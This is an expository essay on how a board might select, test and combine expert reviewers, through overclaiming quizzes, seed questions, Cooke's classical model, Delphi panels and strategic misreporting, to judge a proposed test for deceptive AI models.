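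But warnings don't remove sincere overclaiming. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* that 100 people rated their knowledge of 15 terms, including the fictitious "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". In another experiment, self-declared experts were still the most likely to claim knowledge of invented terms after a warning. The researchers also made some people feel knowledgeable by giving them an easy geography quiz, and those people then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the researchers assigned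 the quizzes at random, this is good evidence that feeling like an expert causes overclaiming.

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more about a topic overclaimed less. This effect was strongest among those who also considered themselves experts. It was modest, however, so a real specialist may still make a false claim of knowledge or two.

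The technique has other weaknesses. *Vocabulary overclaiming* notes that the choice of invented items affects how many people claim to know them, and that nobody checks whether respondents know the real items they claim. The board could ask candidates to define a few of the real items in one sentence each. It would also have to search for its invented terms before using them, because AI researchers coin phrases so quickly that a term like "gradient quarantine" could be in real use by the time the academic sees it. Still, this sign is harder to inflate than a self-rating, since a candidate who claims to know every item also claims the invented ones.

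### Why nominations come back to the same people

Peer nomination draws on knowledge that a CV leaves out, such as who did the difficult part of a joint paper. It is also harder to inflate alone. But people can only nominate those they have heard of, and they tend to trust the judgement of people who agree with them.

A *nomination chain* makes this problem worse. The board asks one expert for names, asks those people for more names, and so on. Suppose the field has two equally large schools of thought, and each person draws 90% of their nominations from their own school. If the board starts with one person who names three others, each of whom names three more, and no name repeats, the list will have 13 people. On average, about 11 will belong to the first person's school. When names begin to repeat, the board may think it has found the field's leading experts, but it may only have found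 a group of people who know each other.

If the board starts one chain of recommendations in each school, it can expect equal numbers of reviewers from each. It could begin with someone who backs the proposer's method, someone who backs the rival method, and perhaps someone who doubts that any test for deception can work. The board needs some knowledge of the field's disputes to do this, and equal numbers will overrepresent a small school. That is acceptable if the board wants the best objections from each side, but reporting the panel's average as the field's opinion would be misleading. The board may still miss people who belong to no school.

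In the reef study, participants each named three people they considered experts, but no one had recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants. The 13 nominated experts who took part did not do detectably better than six people whom others had named as insightful non-experts, though groups that small could hide a real difference. Participants also nominated 85 men as experts and only 37 women, yet the women who took part made slightly more accurate best guesses. The women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men's, partly because the women gave somewhat wider ranges.

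Asking for insightful non-experts produced a more even list, with 37 men and 31 women. A board could similarly ask each nominator for someone they respect but usually disagree with. That would also make it harder for a nominator with a stake to steer the verdict, because a proposer can otherwise do so without asking anyone to lie, by naming three colleagues who sincerely believe in his method.

### Is a quiz a fair test of a reviewer?

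An eminent scientist who did badly in one of these workshops might reply that reviewing a proposal is nothing like guessing the values in an unpublished table. A good reviewer notices that a control group is missing or that the team has never built the equipment it needs. Someone could do this very well and still estimate quantities poorly.

That reply is right about written criticism. Neither Burgman and colleagues nor the reef study tested whether people could find the flaws in a plan, so their results are no reason to ignore a senior researcher's list of objections. But the reply is much weaker when applied to the board's other request, the probability that the deception test will pass a trial within two years, because that is an estimate of an uncertain quantity. The reef study asked for forecasts of events that had not yet happened, so the eminent scientist can't dismiss its questions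 as trivia, and experience and self-ratings didn't predict accuracy there either.

The reply also doesn't support relying on credentials. If a quiz fails to measure the skill of judging proposals, someone still has to show that a long CV does. Burgman and colleagues recommend test questions like those the experts will have to answer for the actual decision. For this board, that would mean seed questions about the results of earlier trials and projects. Reviewers might object to being tested, but only one of the 124 people who came to the workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

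### The five candidates ranked

Suppose the board collects all these signs for its five candidates. Everyone except the forecaster has a doctorate, so degrees don't help the board choose among the other four.

| Candidate | Years in research | Relevant papers | Self-rating (0–10) | Nominations, chain from proposer | Nominations, chain from rival | Overclaiming accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
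| Former co-author | 12 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Developer's employee | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Rival researcher | 15 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Generalist forecaster | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Academic | 28 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The academic has the most years of experience but the lowest accuracy score on the overclaiming test. The employee has the highest accuracy score but only two papers, because her company keeps most of its work private. A single answer about an invented term can change a score by more than her lead over the rival and the co-author, so the board should treat the three as equal. Whether the co-author or the rival ranks higher in peer nominations depends on where the nominations start.

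If the board chose two reviewers by their papers and self-ratings, it would get the rival and the co-author, who have the clearest reasons to push the probability down and up, respectively. People publish most about the methods they have committed their careers to, so a board that selects for visible expertise will often choose people with a stake in the outcome.

The forecaster would rank below the others in almost every column, but none of the columns measures forecasting skill. The board has good reason to keep her to estimate the probability and to ask the three specialists what could go wrong with the test. The academic is harder to judge, since six invented terms are weak grounds for rejecting anyone. The board could ask him how he would run the third-party trial and see whether he asks where the 100 deceptive models are supposed to come from.

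## Testing experts on questions with known answers

The board could also test candidates with *seed questions*. The answer to a seed question is a number from the candidate's own field that the organisers know, or soon will, but the candidate does not. For example, the board could ask how many deceptive models a rival detector caught in an unpublished trial. It can then compare each answer with the result, regardless of the candidate's CV.

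The best-developed way of using seeds is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke introduced in the late 1980s. Organisers have since used it to estimate the risks of nuclear accidents, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on Montserrat. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an early experiment with teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers scored significantly better on technical questions, but the two groups did about equally well on general knowledge, so a test of expertise needs seeds from the experts' own field.

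### From three numbers to a weight

For each seed question, the expert gives three values: one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being above the true number, one with a 50% chance (the median), and one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty correctly, over many seed questions about 5% of the true answers will fall in the bottom interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the top one.

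*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical guide to the method, measures the mismatch between these expected shares and the observed ones as

statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seeds, pᵢ is the expected share in interval i, and sᵢ is the observed share. An empty interval adds nothing. The *calibration score* is then the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by bad luck (the calculation uses a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is a poor excuse.

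Suppose the board gives ten seeds to the former co-author and the academic.

| | Below 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above 95% value | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | | |
| Co-author | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Academic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The co-author's statistic is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.5 ln 1.111) = 20 × 0.075 = 1.5. The academic does much worse because six of the ten true answers fell outside the ranges he was 90% sure would contain them.

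Calibration alone would reward people for being vague, so the model adds an *information score*. The analyst picks a range wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, plus a margin. If rᵢ is the share of that range that interval i covers, then

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the seeds. On a range from 0 to 100, suppose the co-author typically gives 40, 60 and 80, while the academic gives 55, 60 and 65. Their information scores are 0.56 and 1.76. The academic's is higher because his answers are more specific, and this score takes no account of whether they are right.

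An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The product is about 0.38 for the co-author and 0.003 for the academic, so the co-author gets 99% of the weight. Calibration affects the weights most because it varies far more, typically by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst expert in a study. The model also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The software usually chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. At a cut-off of 0.05, the academic would get no weight.

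Many experts score poorly on calibration. Across 49 studies, only 140 of 530 experts scored above 0.05, although most studies had at least one or two who did.

### Weighted panels against plain averages

Weighting experts by their answers to the seed questions is worth the effort only if it beats a plain average. The true answers to a study's main questions seldom arrive in time to check this, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two methods on the seed questions. In each of 33 studies, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, scored the resulting panel on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted panel had a better combined score than the equally weighted one in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins would be about one in a thousand.

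The weighted panel's combined score was on average 1.44 times the equally weighted panel's, but the ratio ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 in a study of flight crew errors. The ratio depended largely on whether the panel included a good expert. It averaged 1.54 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 in the other studies.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted panel did better than the equally weighted one in 42 of them. It did better because it gave narrower ranges. On seed questions that had not been used to set the weights, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A funder comparing projects might well accept slightly worse calibration to get a much narrower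 range, but a regulator whose main fear is a panel that is too sure of a system's safety has less reason to.

For single best guesses, most of the benefit came from asking for ranges. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' medians, the typical error was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted panel and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted panel that combined the experts' full distributions before taking a median. The equally weighted panel's errors were therefore only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted panel's. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to 200 with or without performance weights. A board that has no time to write questions with known answers can get much of this improvement by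 asking each reviewer for three values instead of one.

Critics question how the two kinds of panel were compared. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that earlier evaluations judged the model by the same score it uses to set weights, and on the same seeds. Holding out 20% of the seeds addresses the reuse of seeds but not the reuse of the score. Another measure is how close the panel's median comes to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis in which the weighted panel was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions, but those predictions came from only 62 studies, so they amount to far fewer than 75 million independent pieces of evidence. In an earlier reply to critics, Cooke (2008) reported no significant difference between the two kinds of panel on this measure.

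Clemen (2008, *Comment on Cooke's classical method*) asked how well the model performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine, which could easily be chance. A later analysis of 40 studies by other researchers also found no significant difference.

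Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 chance of heads, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the panel's probability of tails is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel's probability of tails falls to 0.32. The analyst then tests the panel on the tail that was removed. The bias is real, and holding out 20% of the seeds probably doesn't remove it completely, which makes the 26 wins somewhat more impressive.

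In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned the value of weighting experts unequally, and in a rejoinder they argued that only experiments could settle the matter. A reply under the same title criticized their evaluation for not using the public data on how experts perform. Cooke co-wrote both large favourable comparisons and has worked on the method for over 30 years, a stake that a board should know about. But he has published the data, so anyone who distrusts his analysis can redo it.

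A deeper objection is that differences between experts may be mostly noise. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes opponents who think that stable differences are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences were noise by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. If they were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels' scores in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

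It is easier to tell that some experts are better than to tell which ones. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

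### How many seeds are enough

Ten seed questions can show that an expert is badly overconfident, but not much more. If her 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, she still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the classical model probably needs more than ten seed questions, and notes that the main drawback of adding more is the time experts spend answering them.

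Adding seeds helps less when their answers share a cause. An economist who is asked about growth in ten countries just before an unexpected oil shock will be wrong in the same direction ten times because of one mistake. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related seeds. A cut-off that should have rejected 5% of them rejected up to 68%. In three real studies on political violence, terrorism and the oil market, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds will carry no more information than about 15 unrelated ones.

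### Traits and short tests that predict accuracy

If questions with known answers are scarce, a board can look for general forecasting skill instead. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu gave volunteers psychological tests, then followed them through two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. The tests were most useful early on, when few questions had resolved, and past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results came in. A board could therefore give new reviewers a short reasoning test and rely on it less as their records grow.

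Another short test checks whether a candidate's forecasts are consistent, which doesn't require known answers. If a reviewer gives the deception test a 0.5 chance of passing its trial within one year and later gives it a 0.4 chance within two, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. A candidate who often contradicts himself is probably not thinking carefully about probabilities. However, a candidate can easily pass this test and still overstate, because his forecasts can be consistently too optimistic.

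Building a record of each expert's accuracy takes time, and participants may not stay long enough. Hanea and colleagues ran forecasting groups for four years in a tournament organised by an American intelligence research agency. From the third year, they put the previous year's best performers into a separate group, without telling them, to see whether their accuracy would last. Only eight of the 150 participants returned every year, and nobody answered more than 96 of the 155 questions. Specialists with full-time jobs in AI would probably be no easier to keep.

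### Passing without knowing anything

A candidate can also score well on the classical model without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose all ten seeds are percentages that are certain to lie between 1 and 99. On four of them, he gives 1, 99 and 99.5 as his three values, so the true answer must fall in the second interval. On five, he gives 0.5, 1 and 99, which puts it in the third. On the last, he gives 99, 99.3 and 99.6, which puts it in the first. His observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, and his calibration score is 0.68, the same as the co-author's. His information score is about 2.1, nearly four times the co-author's, because he puts much of his probability in very narrow intervals.

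Anyone who read the trickster's answers would see that they were absurd, but they show why Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to be honest about *each* quantity. The technical guide claims that honesty gives the best expected score in the long run, but this claim concerns how often the true answers land in each interval across the whole set. The trickster gets those frequencies right while answering every question dishonestly.

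In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra considered a forecaster who gives the probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. He may choose his forecasts partly at random, and the test checks only his long-run calibration. They proved that he can pass the test no matter what the weather does, even if an opponent who knows his method picks the weather.

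To see roughly how, suppose it has rained on 50% of the days when he said 40%, and on 40% of the days when he said 50%. He tosses a coin to choose between those two forecasts. If it rains, a forecast of 50% improves his record and a forecast of 40% worsens it. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. Either way, the expected improvement offsets the expected harm, and his accumulated errors shrink relative to the number of days as the days add up.

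This method requires giving candidates feedback, which the board can withhold. In the classical model, candidates don't learn their results while answering the seed questions. The board can also reward both specificity and calibration.

Alvaro Sandroni's *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) covers far more than calibration tests. Its result applies to any test of a single expert that uses only forecasts and outcomes and ends after a fixed number of outcomes. Someone who knows the true probabilities must also be able to pass the test at least, say, 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that someone who knows nothing can then pass at least 95% of the time too, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

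The proof treats the test as a game between the expert and nature. If the expert knew the probabilities that generate the outcomes, he could pass by reporting them. A standard theorem about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss then guarantees that he has a random strategy that does equally well when he doesn't know them.

Most of these assumptions don't hold for real panels, which usually helps the board. A board compares several experts on the same questions, reads their reasons, and can dismiss some possibilities as ridiculous before it starts. It can also use a test that fails some knowledgeable people, as Calleo found the classical model does when seed questions are related. The theorem doesn't apply to such a test, but the board loses good reviewers by using it. The theorem also shows only that a winning random strategy exists, not that it is easy to find. An academic who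 wants a prestigious appointment is much more likely to guess than to work one out.

Perhaps the board could offer terms that only a knowledgeable person would accept. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues studied such contracts in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (2011). Suppose everyone knows that 40% of tests like this one pass their trials. The board pays a reviewer according to how much his forecast improves on a forecast of 0.4, measured by the Brier score, and charges a fee of 0.04 on the same scale. If he believes the probability is *q* and says so, he expects to gain

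(*q* − 0.4)² − 0.04

A reviewer who has learned that the real chance is 0.1, or that it is 0.7, expects to gain 0.05, so he accepts. Someone who knows only the 0.4 figure expects to lose 0.04, so he declines. But a specialist who has studied the proposal for a month and concluded that its chance is 0.4 also expects to lose 0.04. No contract can attract her and deter the ignorant candidate, because they have the same beliefs about the outcome and so value every contract equally.

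These contracts assume that reviewers care only about the payment and will pay a fine when they do badly, but boards rarely fine their reviewers. The academic might also accept an expected loss to get the appointment, and the co-author might accept one to get his friend's proposal funded.

### Which seeds resemble the question

Seed questions help only if people who do well on them also do well on the question the board cares about. For the deception test, some kinds of seed question are much closer to the board's question than others.

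| Possible seed | Resemblance to the board's question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New models' scores on ability benchmarks | Weak: concerns how fast AI improves | Many seeds share one cause |
| Unpublished results of earlier detector trials | Strong | Few exist, and candidates may have run them |
| Whether past grants met their targets on time | Good for judging plans and teams | Results take years |
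| Number of cyberattacks that used AI | Weak here, stronger for a regulator | Poor records |

Good records for scoring experts are uncommon. Jackson and colleagues note that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack, even when other sources have confirmed it. They add that as more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could do without it. There would then be no firm answer against which to score an expert's estimate of how much AI helps an attacker.

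Benchmark scores are the easiest source of seed questions, and experts have not done well on them. In its 2022 existential-risk tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) gave an average probability of 2.3% that this would happen by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The specialists were less wrong on this question, even though many of them had careers in AI and most of the superforecasters did not. A board that had lowered the specialists' figure to correct for insider optimism would have made it less accurate.

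The benchmark seeds are weak evidence for giving the specialists more weight on everything to do with AI. An underestimate on mathematics and an underestimate on coding may both come from one mistaken belief about the speed of progress, so a whole set of benchmark seeds might count for only a few independent ones. The board also can't use that mistake to decide how to adjust a forecast about the deception test, because faster progress could make detectors better or make models better at hiding from them.

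A regulator's question is even harder, because checking very small probabilities takes an enormous number of seeds. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated accidents a 0.01% chance when the real chance is 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens and her record looks perfect. A regulator would need about 300 such seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. Scoring her 5%, 50% and 95% values doesn't test this part of her judgement at all, so a regulator who used the classical model would be assuming that someone who is careful about ordinary uncertainty is equally careful about remote disasters.

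Some participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues wanted to try using language models in place of scarce experts. A model could answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon, but its training data may contain the answers. Jackson and colleagues also regard checking such estimates against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

### Honest on the seeds, overstated on the proposal

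The co-author has earned 99% of the weight by answering ten seeds honestly. The board now asks him and the academic for the probability that the deception test will pass. He believes it is 0.55 and says 0.8, while the academic says 0.4. The effect of his misreport on the panel's answer is

*w* × (*r* − *b*)

where *w* is his weight and, as before, *r* is his report and *b* his belief. With equal weights, it would have been 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13. With the weights from the seeds, it is 0.25, and the panel's answer is almost exactly 0.8. Being honest on the seeds was the best thing he could do to make his overstatement count.

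If friendship makes a reviewer too hopeful about this method but not about others, he will be well calibrated on ordinary seed questions and sincerely wrong about the proposal. Seed questions detect general overconfidence, but a personal stake may bias only the answers related to it.

The board could write seed questions that the motive to overstate does affect. It might ask the proposer's co-author to estimate the results of ten trials of the proposer's method, some finished but unpublished and others still to come, without telling him which are which. If he raises all his estimates, the results of the finished trials will show that they were too high. Suppose that once all ten trials have finished, the true results fall below his lowest value four times, between that and his median five times, and above his median once. His calibration score would drop from 0.68 to 0.002. Sincere optimism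 about the method would lower his score in the same way.

This test only works if the expert can't tell the finished trials from the planned ones, and he may have heard the results because he used to work with the person who runs them. The board would need a third party to run some trials and keep the results from anyone close to the proposer. Few methods in AI safety have had even ten trials of any kind. With only three or four finished trials hidden among the planned ones, the board could catch a gross exaggeration but couldn't distinguish a modest one from bad luck.

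## Delphi panels and what anonymity can correct

Most boards won't have ten trials to hide among a reviewer's questions. They can instead let experts correct each other. But in an ordinary meeting, people often change their minds, or refuse to, for bad reasons. The academic has the longest career, so the others may defer to him. The co-author may stick to 0.8 because he has already said it aloud. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, designed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to let a group share what it knows without these pressures.

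### Counting bombs at RAND

*An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial that took place about a decade before the paper was published. Seven experts (four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount.

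The trial illustrates the features now associated with Delphi. *Anonymity* meant that the experts answered separately instead of arguing face to face. They answered five *rounds* of questionnaires, roughly a week apart. Between rounds the organisers asked each expert for his reasoning and any facts he needed, then gave *controlled feedback* by passing on useful facts and considerations without saying who had raised them. The result was a *statistical summary* of the group's central answer and the spread around it, so nobody had to sign a joint statement.

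The answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round and from 167 to 360 in the last, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

Nobody could find out whether the growing agreement brought the group closer to the truth. If the right number was 1,000, the first range contained it and the last one did not. The organisers also chose which considerations to pass on, which may have produced some of the agreement.

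### Delphi against other groups

Later experiments used questions with known answers. A 1996 study by Rowe and Wright found that accuracy improved even without feedback. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), they counted the studies that compared Delphi panels with other methods. In 12 studies, Delphi panels were more accurate than the average of people who had answered once, alone. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured group methods.

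Many of those studies used students, and few of the panellists probably cared which answer won. The tally is therefore decent evidence that Delphi reduces honest error, but almost no evidence about how it works with experts who gain from a particular verdict.

Harold Sackman had attacked the method 25 years earlier in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report for RAND itself. He complained that organisers of Delphi studies ignored professional standards for questionnaires, asked vague questions and were careless about who counted as an expert. He thought the procedure pushed panellists towards the middle, and that organisers then mistook the result for real agreement. He also objected to anonymity, because a panellist who never has to defend an answer can give it without much thought. Sackman recommended that people stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it.

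Delphi's defenders replied that he was mostly describing badly run studies, and Rowe and Wright's tally supports the defenders on accuracy. It doesn't address his point about accountability, which matters much more when panellists have a stake in the outcome.

### Putting the discussion back

Some organisers now combine private answers with a discussion, as Burgman and colleagues did in their workshops. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The final figure combines only the answers experts give after the discussion.

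As in those workshops, experts say how confident they are in the ranges they give. Letting them choose their own confidence level is supposed to make them less overconfident than demanding a 90% range, but the organisers then have to convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose the forecaster's best guess is that the deception test will catch 80 of the 100 deceptive models, and she is 60% confident that the number will be between 70 and 86. To get a rough 90% range, an organiser can multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives 65 to 89.

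The conversation makes the panel less anonymous. A panellist who argues for a high figure in front of the others has committed himself to it, and anyone who disagrees knows whom they are contradicting. But the conversation also lets panellists discover that they have understood the question differently. It is probably worthwhile for a board that mainly worries about misunderstanding, though one more worried that panellists will defer to an eminent professor may prefer the older, anonymous method.

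### Which stakes depend on an audience

Anonymity helps when a reviewer's stake depends on other people knowing what the reviewer said. The co-author can give the deception test 0.55 without his friend finding out. The employee can criticise a method that her manager likes. The academic can't impress the other panellists with a bold answer if they don't know it is his, although he can still list the appointment on his CV.

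Anonymity does not remove the employee's or the rival's reasons to misreport. The value of the employee's shares depends on the verdict, whoever contributed to it, and the rival gains as much from an anonymous rejection as from a signed one. Anonymity also removes a deterrent, since nobody will connect either of them with a ridiculous figure. It does not correct sincere bias either. If friendship has already raised the co-author's belief from 0.4 to 0.55, privacy only makes it easier for him to report 0.55.

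The feedback between rounds can help a panelist who has a stake in the outcome. He sees the group's answers before giving his last one, so he knows how much he has to overstate to move the result. The others read his reasons without his name, so if he is a friend of the proposer, they can't discount his praise for the method on that basis. In a small field they might still guess who he is, for example if he cites an unpublished trial that only three people attended.

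A board can recover much of the accountability by keeping a record of the panellists' names but hiding them from the other panellists and the proposer. It could then ask an outlier to explain, and score everyone once the trial is over. The employee would have to trust the board not to tell her company, so this works badly if the company has a seat on the board.

### One false answer among nine

One dishonest panellist can shift both the mean and the median of a panel's estimates. Suppose nine panellists believe that the deception test has a probability of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.60, so the mean and median are both 0.40. If the panellist who believes 0.20 reports 0.90 instead, the mean rises by 0.7/9, or about 0.08, to 0.48. The median moves up one rank to 0.45.

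The median also gives her no reason to exaggerate wildly, because reporting 0.46 would have moved it just as far. Someone who already believes 0.50 can't raise the median at all. With the mean, any further exaggeration moves the result further, so a panellist who expects others to exaggerate in the opposite direction has a reason to report an extreme value.

However, when a panel is split into two camps, one panellist can change the median a lot by shifting it a single rank. If five panellists say 0.2 and four say 0.7, the median is 0.2. If one of the five switches to 0.9, the median rises to 0.7, while the mean rises by the same 0.08 as before.

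The choice between the median and the mean matters most for rare disasters. Suppose eight reviewers put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 0.01% and the ninth puts it at 5%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.56%, about 56 times as high, almost entirely because of the ninth reviewer. The median is clearly better if she is exaggerating, but if she is the only one who has seen the system's monitoring fail, it discards the most important information the panel has. No formula can distinguish these cases, so a regulator has to read her reasons before deciding how to combine the numbers.

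### When most of the panel leans the same way

The median protects against bias only when biased panellists are in the minority. Suppose the evidence warrants an estimate of 0.4, unbiased panellists say 0.4, and biased ones say 0.7. With four biased members out of nine, the mean is 0.53 and the median is still 0.4. With five, the mean is 0.57 and the median is 0.7, which makes the median less accurate than the mean.

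The five don't need to conspire or even misreport their views. A board that recruits through one chain of nominations can easily fill most of its seats with people who sincerely believe in the same method. Weighting panelists by their answers to seed questions might not help either, since all five may be well calibrated on everything else.

Further rounds can spread the bias. After the first round, the organisers tell the panel that the median is 0.7. The four unbiased members wonder what they have missed and move halfway towards it, from 0.4 to 0.55. The other five see that most people agree with them and stay at 0.7. The panel now looks more united, because the gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved from 0.3 to 0.15, but the mean has moved further from the evidence, rising from 0.57 to 0.63.

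Delphi's supporters reasonably reply that they expect the people who know most to hold firm and the people who know least to move, which should improve the group's judgement. But someone protecting a reputation also holds firm. If the organisers see only that the co-author didn't change his answer, they can't tell whether he was sure of his evidence or loyal to his friend.

The people running a Delphi panel can at least keep the first-round answers, which were given before panellists could influence one another, and ask anyone who changed their answer what persuaded them. "I hadn't realised that the third party already has the 100 models" is a good reason to revise, but "Most people seem to be higher" is a weaker one unless the others reached their views independently.

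### Three rounds with 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The organisers recruited them through direct invitations, nominations from other participants, professional networks and a public application form. They could track responses for 826 people invited directly or through nominations, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Of the full panel, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

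Participants chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. In later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers, anonymous comments, and language-model summaries of those comments.

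On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The probability was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the concentration of power (18.0%). When participants assumed that governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five risks stayed above 10%, with the highest at about 12%, and none fell below 5%.

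Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. This is mostly true for a single person's interest. With 84 people rating weapons and cyberattacks, someone who answered 100% instead of 10% would raise the average by about one percentage point. Environmental harm had only 34 raters, so the same exaggeration would add 2.6 points, enough to raise a risk from just under 8% to the 10% threshold.

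Aggregating answers does not correct for an interest that most of the panel shares. Only nine participants worked at companies developing the most advanced AI, while about two thirds of those who named their type of employer worked at universities or other research organisations. The panel is therefore unlikely to share an interest in calling AI safe. It is easier to imagine a shared interest in calling AI dangerous, because many participants have built careers on studying its dangers.

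Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys like theirs may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. That would be the opposite of Tichy's finding that self-rated experts were the most hopeful about their own technologies. Since only people who claimed to know a risk rated its severity, each specialty was partly judging its own importance.

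The panel's answers were anonymous, but many of the panelists are named among the paper's 188 authors, so they share the credit for a striking result without having to defend their own figures. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and employs two of the authors. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. None of this is evidence that anyone skewed an answer, but anonymity makes it harder to find out whether anyone did.

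The averages also hide disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and they set no consensus threshold for those estimates. An average of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone said about 20%, or one in which a quarter said 80% and the rest said 2%. For ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, they defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and a majority on the median itself. The main text puts that majority at more than 60%, but the supplement puts it at more than 50%.

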